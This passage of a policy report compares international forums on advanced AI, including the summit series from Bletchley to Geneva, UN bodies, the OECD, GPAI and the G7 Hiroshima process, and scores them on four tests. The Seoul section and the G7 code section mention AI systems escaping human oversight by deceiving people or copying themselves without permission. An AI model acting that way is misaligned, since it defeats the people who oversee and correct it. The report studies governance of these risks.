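# International forums on advanced AI: which institutions can host the dialogue, and how they have performed

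## What international forums on advanced AI are for, and how to judge them

International forums on advanced AI are the meetings and standing bodies in which governments, often with companies and researchers, discuss what the most capable AI systems can do and how to limit the harm. Some are summits, such as the series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Others are part of the United Nations, the G7 (seven large advanced economies) or the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy). The United States and China also hold direct talks, and each has begun to build its own coalition. Some people want a binding treaty instead, with an agency to enforce it.

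People who disagree about which international forums on advanced AI work often want different things from them. Some want a forum to get governments to agree on how large the danger is, while others want it to get a company to hold back a dangerous model. A fair comparison has to judge forums on each of these jobs separately.

### Frontier AI, transformative AI and severe risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. "Advanced AI" means nearly the same thing. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, applies the term to systems, including specialised ones, that match or exceed the most powerful available.

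Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His colleague Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most readers underestimated how large a change this meant. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change that followed the Black Death or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy put the chance of AI on that scale by 2036 at 10% or more, a view Muehlhauser called very contentious. The definition is also hard to apply because it describes the size of an effect rather than a kind of machine,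 so nobody can test a model for it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it would be far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" required.

Diplomats have worked with something narrower. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two cases of severe risk, in a text that the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The first is a system that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a system able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying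 itself without permission. Laboratories can try to measure both, which they can't do with an industrial revolution.

### Why people look beyond national law

Suppose a company trains a model in one country, a customer in a second uses it to design a pathogen, and the outbreak starts in a third. The third country's laws never applied to the company. The governments at the Bletchley summit had this kind of case in mind when they called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

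Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add a point about competition. A state with looser rules may gain an edge, which tempts its rivals to loosen theirs, so all of them could gain from a common floor that none wants to adopt alone. Developers also work across several jurisdictions at once. Whatever the reason, international bodies have been busy: drawing on a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues count 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 from national authorities. (The count gives a guideline and a statute the same weight.)

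None of this proves that the world needs another forum. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the proposals, describes two alternatives. Some writers would rely on national measures with effects abroad, such as export controls on AI chips, or rules for a market so large that companies follow them elsewhere too. Others hold that existing international law is already broad enough to cover AI. Supporters of a forum therefore have to show what its meetings would add to national measures and existing law.

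### Five jobs, rarely done by one body

A forum can build a shared view of the evidence, set an agenda, obtain promises, check that they are kept, or punish breaches. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that the forum will succeed at the next.

One purpose of an international forum is to provide evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which has 40 members from all five UN regions, presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel warned that reliable methods of control lag behind what AI agents can do. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

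The UN's member states can put almost any subject on the international agenda. In autumn 2023 they adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that stressed the need to understand and address the problem. Even though it was non-binding, five countries including India and Russia voted against it, and eight more, including China, abstained, according to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. The resolution put the subject before every government, but it brought the states that mattered most no closer to a commitment.

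At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). But the commitments were voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking them, and the two-day summit left no inspectors to check compliance.

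Checking is work for specialists. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of several government bodies known as AI safety institutes, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the Center has no licence to withhold, and a worrying test result does not by itself stop a release.

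Punishing violations requires a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU fine companies that break the rules in its market. The EU cannot bind the US or Chinese government, however, and in 2026 it delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The later jobs depend on the earlier ones, since nobody can punish a breach that nobody has detected, or detect one when the promise is too vague to tell what would break it. This also means that some common complaints are misplaced, such as the objection that a scientific panel can't enforce anything, since enforcement was never its job.

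### Governments alone, or governments and others

A multilateral forum is run by and for governments. A multi-stakeholder forum also gives a formal role to companies, researchers and civil society (such as charities, campaign groups and unions). Many bodies mix the two. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), first held in Geneva in July 2026, all 193 UN member states met alongside companies, academics and civil society.

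A forum that consults only governments can end up with different priorities from one that also consults other groups. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

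### Many bodies and nobody in charge

The table lists the main forums and three related agreed texts: the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention. The counts for Pax Silica and the bodies founded in 2026 come from Tanner and colleagues.

| Date | Forum or instrument | Who belongs or took part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other governments that choose to adhere | Non-binding |
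| 2020 | Global Partnership on AI, now hosted by the OECD | Governments that profess shared democratic values | Non-binding |
| 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | All UNESCO member states | Non-binding |
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct | The G7 and the EU; companies may apply the code | Voluntary |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration | Non-binding |
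| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; 16 companies, with four more later | Non-binding |
| 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe members and other states that join | Binding on states that ratify it |
| 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Government testing bodies from a small group of countries | Non-binding |
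| February 2025 | Paris summit | Governments, companies and others at France's invitation | Non-binding |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain coalition | 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 | Non-binding |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Governments, companies and others at India's invitation | Non-binding |
| July 2026 | UN Panel (first report) | 40 experts | Advisory |
| July 2026 | UN Dialogue (first session) | All 193 UN member states, with other groups | Non-binding |
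| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | 29 countries signed the agreement to found it | Founding agreement; powers over AI still unclear |
| June 2027 (planned) | Geneva summit | Participants not yet settled | Non-binding, if it follows the earlier summits |

Only the Council of Europe's convention sets binding rules on AI, and it binds states, which must deal with companies through their own law. The table is also far from complete. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred bodies.

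Political scientists call such a set of institutions a regime complex, a term from Raustiala and Victor (2004), *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, where it is defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. At least five sets of international arrangements dealt with it, including a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the trade rules on patents and the convention on biodiversity. A decision under one did not overrule a decision under another. Raustiala and Victor expected this overlap to lead governments to take issues to whichever forum suited them, which is known as forum shopping. They also expected negotiators to write broad rules open to several readings, so that contradictions between forums did not show.

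The summer of 2026 looks much like that. In late June the United States hosted the Pax Silica summit in Washington. Less than two weeks later it took part in the UN Dialogue only at working level, and a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and growth. Meanwhile, China was collecting signatures in Shanghai for its own organisation.

Researchers disagree about whether having so many forums does harm. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defends the arrangement because the technology changes fast, no single body could keep up with all of it, and consolidation now would be premature. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider the existing set of institutions weak, but would strengthen it rather than replace it. Cihon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that much depends on how well the central body is designed,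 which is sensible but difficult to act on. Any one forum is hard to judge in practice because several ask for similar things at the same time.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every forum:

1. Were those who build frontier AI present?
2. Was severe risk on the agenda?
3. Did anyone promise something specific?
4. Did they do it?

"Those who build" covers the companies and the governments with power over them. According to the UN Panel, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15%. A meeting that includes neither country may do useful work, but it leaves out most of the capacity to build these systems.

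A forum passes the agenda test only if its agenda covers mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. A mention of "safety" is not enough, because the word also covers other serious subjects, such as protecting children from chatbots and stopping fake images.

In a specific promise, someone commits to do a stated thing by a stated date, so that an outsider could tell if it failed. Judging this requires the text itself, because an announcement can overstate it. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release on the Seoul summit, said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had signed a weaker text, in which they planned to work with others on identifying such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. That wording has a subject and a deadline, but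 it only just counts as specific because an ambition to develop proposals is hard to break.

The tests favour forums that make promises. A scientific panel makes none, so the last two questions become whether it produced the assessment it was set up to produce and whether anyone used it.

The four measures do not include attendance or signatures, the figures that hosts like to announce. Eleven parties signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Thirty-five countries signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the Pax Silica summit, which Tanner and colleagues describe as aligning them on a pro-growth approach to AI. The joint statement had about three times as many signatories, without a matching increase in attention to severe risk. Loosely worded texts are also easier to sign. An earlier study of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, summarised by Guey and colleagues, found apparent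 agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement about what they meant.

Showing that a forum caused what came after it is harder than applying any of the four tests. In their Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues count the founding of national AI safety institutes, in Britain and the United States among others, as an early achievement of the summits. Yet the British prime minister had announced his country's institute the week before Bletchley, according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a notice from the British trade association ADS, so the discussions there cannot have produced it. The prospect of hosting the summit might have, since hosts like to have something to announce, but the order of events cannot settle whether it did. The memo is also partly the testimony of people who took part, though that does not make it wrong. It drew on a workshop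 with organisers of past summits, and one of its authors, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report that it lists among the successes.

The Seoul commitments raise the same difficulty. Only companies that had "not already shared" how they assess risk had to publish their methods, The Star reported, so some of the published safety frameworks existed before Seoul and can't be credited to it. Companies that had published nothing before May 2024 and then did so by the deadline, in the terms they had agreed to, provide better evidence. But even they were also under pressure from the G7's code of conduct and from customers, insurers and legislators at home. A claim that a forum caused a change is strongest when the timing fits, the wording matches and the company or government had shown no sign of making the change beforehand. Without these, the evidence shows only that someone made a promise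 and later kept it.

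## The case for dedicated AI summits

Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the AI summits in turn. The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff, so each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

Supporters of the summits argue first that other forums cover AI too broadly. When Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo, shortly before the Paris summit, they saw no other forum dedicated to the most capable AI systems. The OECD, the G7 and the UN all treated AI as one broad subject, so discussion of models that could help someone make a pathogen competed for time with copyright and schooling. A narrower subject makes agreement easier. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to its clearly defined scope. The UN now has a dialogue and a scientific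 panel on AI, which partly fill the gap, but both cover far more than frontier systems.

The summits also drew decision-makers, including heads of government and the chief executives of leading AI companies. Velasco and colleagues write in a memo that this strengthened the safety teams inside those companies. They name no specific team or decision, so the claim is hard to check, but two of them worked at Google DeepMind and were well placed to know.

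A summit also sets a deadline. A government that has invited the world's press needs something to announce, so ministries that might otherwise argue over a text for years have to settle it by the opening day. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported for Reuters that Britain published the declaration on the day the summit began, so officials had agreed the wording before most of the discussion took place. Before the New Delhi summit, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its opening lines already matched the adopted text, though the number of signatory countries was still blank. The pressure to agree seems to come more from the date than from what leaders say to each other at the summit. A summit can also be the deadline for promises made at an earlier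 one. In Seoul, companies undertook to present their safety frameworks in Paris.

Swiss officials expect the need for such meetings to grow. In a ministry paper from May 2026, BAKOM (2026), the Swiss communications office, argued that political summits on AI would tend to matter more as governments came to see a race between leading states, and as measures such as American export controls on chips threatened to deepen the division. (Switzerland was preparing to host one at the time, so its officials had every reason to think so.)

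### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited a short list of governments and companies to a closed meeting about AI risk. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the meeting's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. The list of countries extended well beyond the rich democracies to include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, though Russia was absent.

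All 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. Sunak had invited China over the objections of some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. China's endorsement was the result that drew the most attention. China and the United States had now endorsed the same description of the danger. In the text, which the UK Government published, the signatories attributed the risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

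The Bletchley Declaration required little of the governments that signed it. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not require any changes to laws or to companies' models. The governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which was about the only item with a date.

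The more practical promise came on the second day, from a smaller group without China. Allied governments and leading companies agreed that governments should take part in testing new frontier models before and after release. Until then, developers had done nearly all of this testing themselves, and Sunak said they should not be marking their own homework. The plan was voluntary and gave no government the right to stop a release, but Britain had its new institute to carry it out. The United States used the summit to announce its own institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*. The governments also commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

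So Bletchley produced a broad declaration that China endorsed and a testing arrangement that China had no part in. People who cite the summit as proof that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on frontier AI can point only to the declaration.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit had a smaller leaders' session, which Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired by video. Ministers met in person the next day. Ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU adopted the ministers' statement. China sent officials to the ministers' day but does not appear among the signatories, so the two leading AI powers agreed on a text only at the first summit.

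The Seoul ministerial statement is the summit series' most precise statement on severe risk. Governments at Bletchley had expressed concern about biotechnology in general, but the ministers in Seoul named two cases specific enough for a laboratory to test: AI helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and AI escaping human oversight.

Companies went further with the Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, to hold a model back. The deadline worked as supporters say it should, because the companies had promised to have something to show at the next summit, nine months later. Velasco and colleagues add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments made at the summits. If so, a voluntary promise has some influence on how companies comply with a law.

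The agenda had already begun to widen, though. In Seoul, leaders made innovation and inclusivity equal aims alongside safety, but the subject was still advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues cite the summit as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI together with its risks. They distinguish this from adding topics that have no special connection with the most capable systems, which happened next.

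### Paris, February 2025

The Seoul summit had already dropped the word "safety" from its title, and France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and its tracks included the future of work, and innovation and culture. In their memo, finished before the summit opened, Velasco and colleagues called this an interesting model for bringing in more participants. They also worried that it would replace a core group of frontier developers with a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summit series into disputes such as the one over social media.

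About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain, which founded the summit series, refused.

The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign the statement. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, did not explain its objections in detail, but Vice-President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech and dismissed what he called "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. If both explanations are taken at face value, no single change to the wording would have satisfied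 both governments. A stronger passage on security might have won Britain over but would not have addressed Vance's complaint.

On severe risk, the signatories in Paris mostly referred to earlier summits, praising Bletchley and Seoul and noting "the voluntary commitments launched there". In Seoul, ministers had hoped to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds before Paris, one of the few deadlines governments in the series had set themselves. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Investment got more attention, with Macron announcing €109 billion of private money for French AI. The summit did have practical results in other areas. For example, the OECD launched its questionnaire for companies on the G7's code of conduct there.

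### New Delhi, February 2026

About 300,000 people came to India's AI Impact Summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which was written by participants and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, told them that this was deliberate and was meant to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* listed more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure, $20 billion for advanced-technology companies and a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 students who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

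Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ, mainly because governments kept joining. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, which makes the 88 found in most early coverage. The two organisations are probably the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, since both are in the list of endorsers printed in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, though that headline gives a different total. The Indian government then announced further endorsements in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 countries and organisations. Brookings wrote that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations",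 which could mean 92 in total, but the United States is more likely one of the 91.

The Pioneer reported that about 118 countries took part, so roughly a quarter of them had not endorsed the text when the summit ended. Even so, the signatories include the United States, China, the EU and Britain, as Bhavsar (2026) noted in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. They also include Iran, Myanmar and Ukraine, and the headline of NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* adds Russia. Governments that agree on little else could all sign because the declaration requires very little of them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its contents as voluntary principles, arranged under seven headings that the text calls chakras.

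The United States publicly qualified its endorsement when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that the country would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Much of his speech promoted American chips, cloud services and models to other countries as a route to "strategic autonomy", and the administration set out new channels of finance to help them buy. Brookings reads the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington is open to cooperation so long as it is voluntary and non-binding. That seems right, though it is close to the minimum that signing could imply.

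China also endorsed the declaration, but its presence in New Delhi was thin, perhaps partly because the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. Both powers' endorsement did not mean that senior people from the two countries had met to discuss frontier AI.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The language work is relevant to safety because safeguards developed mainly in English can fail in other languages. But the companies kept "flexibility" over tools and methods, so outsiders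 can check little, and neither promise limits what a company may build or release.

### Did the series leave its subject?

Critics of the later summits say the series abandoned the subject that justified it, and the wording of the four texts largely supports this criticism.

Over four summits, safety went from being the purpose of the meeting to being a condition for selling AI. At Bletchley, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm and named misuse and loss of control as its sources. In Seoul, ministers wrote of "severe risks" and described what a model would have to be able to do to pose them. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they listed those words alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and the particular risk they named was to the integrity of information. In New Delhi, governments agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational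 to building trust", and the benefits they hoped for were "economic and social development".

The change is hard to explain as a response to the evidence, because AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. The scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned also continued to cover severe risks. Bengio presented the new edition in New Delhi, and Brookings describes it as notably concrete about how to test for dangerous capabilities and what developers should do when they find them. Specialists at side events discussed testing and the problem that new models quickly outgrow existing tests, but the text that governments endorsed did not include their findings.

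Defenders of the wider agenda reply that it brought in the rest of the world. Most governments have no frontier company to regulate, so they have little reason to attend a meeting devoted to the dangers of machines they can't build. According to Brookings, they fear that economic and regulatory barriers will shut them out of AI, or that they will get systems that don't fit their needs. India was the first host from the global South, and three times as many countries endorsed its declaration as had endorsed Bletchley's. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed it.

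The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because Britain held a small meeting by invitation and every government there endorsed the declaration. The figure of 28 countries reflects how many Sunak invited rather than how many would have come. The wider agenda doesn't explain the American return either. The United States signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was narrow and Joe Biden was president, but refused to sign in Paris, where the agenda was broad. The change of administration explains the refusal better than the choice of topics does. The return probably had more to do with the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" in the New Delhi text, and the chance to promote American exports, than with the breadth of the agenda.

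A better argument for breadth is that countries without frontier companies would still suffer from an engineered pandemic, and some of them may one day host the data centres on which dangerous models run. If governments ever want common rules, they will need these countries to apply them, and it helps if the countries already take part in the discussions. This is a reason to invite them, but it does not explain why severe risk had to be dropped from the text once they arrived. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley wording.

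### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The Council expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

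BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a "Road to Geneva", a series of events to consult governments, companies, researchers and civil society before the summit. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. In July 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said that Switzerland wanted to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Such processes would address a weakness of the summit series, which starts again with every host. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit, in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

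The Swiss plan largely gives up one of the advantages that supporters claim for summits, the attendance of heads of state and government. Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI instead, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* (Switzerland should put risks at the centre of the 2027 AI summit). Ministers may know the subject better, and they produced Seoul's most precise text, but they have less authority to commit a government on the spot.

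Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that in early October 2026, members of the Swiss lower house from all six parliamentary groups demanded that the government put extreme risks at the centre of the AI summit and spend more on it. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations. Until then, Rösti had stressed Switzerland's attractions as a place for research and wanted to keep regulation to a minimum.

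In November the government rejected a motion from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories to use Geneva to begin work on a binding agreement about severe risks, although it shared part of their concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It was willing to accept the motions from the six groups but gave no reasons, cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported. These motions would instruct it to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support a network for independent evaluation and verification. One of the sponsors, the Green member Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column of 25 November that the government had hesitated and then developed an appetite. He wanted the summit to leave behind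 more than a group photo. The lower house had still to vote on the motions, which bind the government only if the upper house also adopts them.

If both houses pass the motions, a summit host will be committed to raising severe risk for the first time since Seoul. The motions would still bind only Switzerland. The US government has already told one summit that it rejects global governance of AI, and a minimum standard is harder for it to accept than a declaration of voluntary principles.

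### The record on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Yes: the United States, China and leading companies | Yes, as the main subject | Partly: a scientific report, another meeting and a plan for government testing without China | Largely: the report and the meeting followed, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models |
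| Seoul | Mostly: companies from both powers signed, but China's government did not | Yes, in the most exact terms so far | Yes: companies on safety frameworks; ministers, loosely, on risk thresholds | Partly: many companies published frameworks; the Paris statement had no thresholds |
| Paris | Yes, but the United States refused to sign | Barely | Not on severe risk | Nothing to judge |
| New Delhi | Yes, though China's presence was thin | Outside the declaration | Two company promises, neither on severe risk | Too early to tell |

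The results on severe risk come almost entirely from the first two summits, which took place within seven months of each other. Velasco and colleagues point out that both hosts, Britain and South Korea, had expertise in the subject, and warn that later hosts might have less. The American administration at the time also wanted an agreement on safety. The format changed little between Seoul and Paris, but the host and the American president were different, which suggests that a summit's results depend heavily on who is in office when it meets.

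## The case for the OECD and the G7

The AI summits start over with each new host, but the OECD has a permanent staff in Paris and a steady income from its members. The G7 has neither, and its presidency moves to another country each year, so its leaders usually give the OECD any AI work that will take longer than a year.

Supporters point first to what the OECD's staff produce. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) lists among their work a definition of an AI system, a scheme for classifying such systems that others used in managing risk, and a project to define and track incidents in which AI does harm. Nobody could do this work in a two-day meeting, and it also requires technical help. Since 2008 the OECD has given outside groups such as businesses a formal place in its discussions and access to most of the documents.

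The members, mostly rich democracies, also have much in common. Brookings argues that small groups of like-minded governments move faster than large groups and are less likely to water down their agreements. They can then offer those agreements to other countries.

The OECD can't order its members to act. Instead, it compares them publicly, as it does with school results, and relies on governments not wanting to come last. For AI, it runs a database of national policies and a monitor of incidents reported in the world's media, and it is building an index of countries' progress. According to the OECD, the UN Panel drew on all three in its first report, so some of this work reaches governments outside the OECD.

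### The AI Principles and their route into law

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019. One of its officials told the World Policy Conference that they were the first AI standards agreed between governments. Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust and safe, and those who build or run it should be accountable. The wording is broad. The transparency principle, as quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), reads "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems", which leaves open what they should disclose and to whom.

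Governments took up the OECD's AI Principles quickly. Brookings traces the Principles to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 and reports that 44 countries backed them in 2019. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, based its own AI principles on them, and by 2024 more than 50 countries on six continents had agreed to them. That year the OECD revised the text to take account of generative AI such as ChatGPT. Under the new version, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is the closest the Principles come to addressing the loss of human control.

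The OECD's clearest influence on law is its definition of an AI system. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the G7's scheme for company reports, summarises the definition as covering machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, use nearly the same words, so a company that sells in several countries doesn't have to work out afresh in each one whether its product counts as AI. But the definition only settles which systems a law covers, and the EU wrote the duties in the AI Act itself.

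Influence on national policy is harder to show. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that the national AI strategies of Colombia, Egypt, India and Indonesia all stress transparency. Yet Indonesia has not adhered to the OECD's Principles, and a government hardly needs the OECD to tell it that transparency is good. (It might have picked the idea up through the G20, of which it is a member.)

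### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada proposed a more ambitious body, an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate science panel. France backed the proposal, and at the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz every member except the United States supported it. According to Brookings, Canada and France saw the panel partly as a check on America's free-market approach. The United States joined the following year, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It also got the name changed, because the Trump administration didn't want one that recalled the climate panel. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started in 2020 with 15 members, and the OECD hosted its secretariat.

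The Partnership soon had problems with governance and funding. Canada and France had set up centres in Montreal and Paris to organise its working groups, so two countries oversaw all the substantive work and the other members felt they had little say. The centres also made it hard to raise money, since it is nearly impossible for one government to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had led them to expect to pay little or nothing. The budget was therefore uncertain, and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

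Brookings regards the confusion over GPAI's mission as its deepest problem. The experts who joined expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for officials and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that was useful. More money would not have solved this, because the governments had never agreed on what the body was for.

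In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own work on AI, and that the combined body, with 44 member countries, would keep the GPAI name. Before the merger, GPAI had grown from 15 members to 29, which Brookings calls its most demonstrable success. Recruiting Argentina, Brazil and Senegal was a diplomatic achievement, but membership nearly doubled in the same years that the experts produced so little.

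GPAI's merger with the OECD supports the case for the OECD, which already had the dues, staff and government contacts that GPAI lacked. But even the seven like-minded governments of the G7 could not agree on the original plan.

### How the Hiroshima process works

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists the four parts of the process: an analysis of the main risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and joint projects.

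The code has the most to do with frontier AI. The G7 published it in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and it asks developers to take 11 actions. These include looking for risks and reducing them, reporting publicly on what their systems can and can't do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The risks it lists include help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves. The code also recommends that developers share information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities", according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024).

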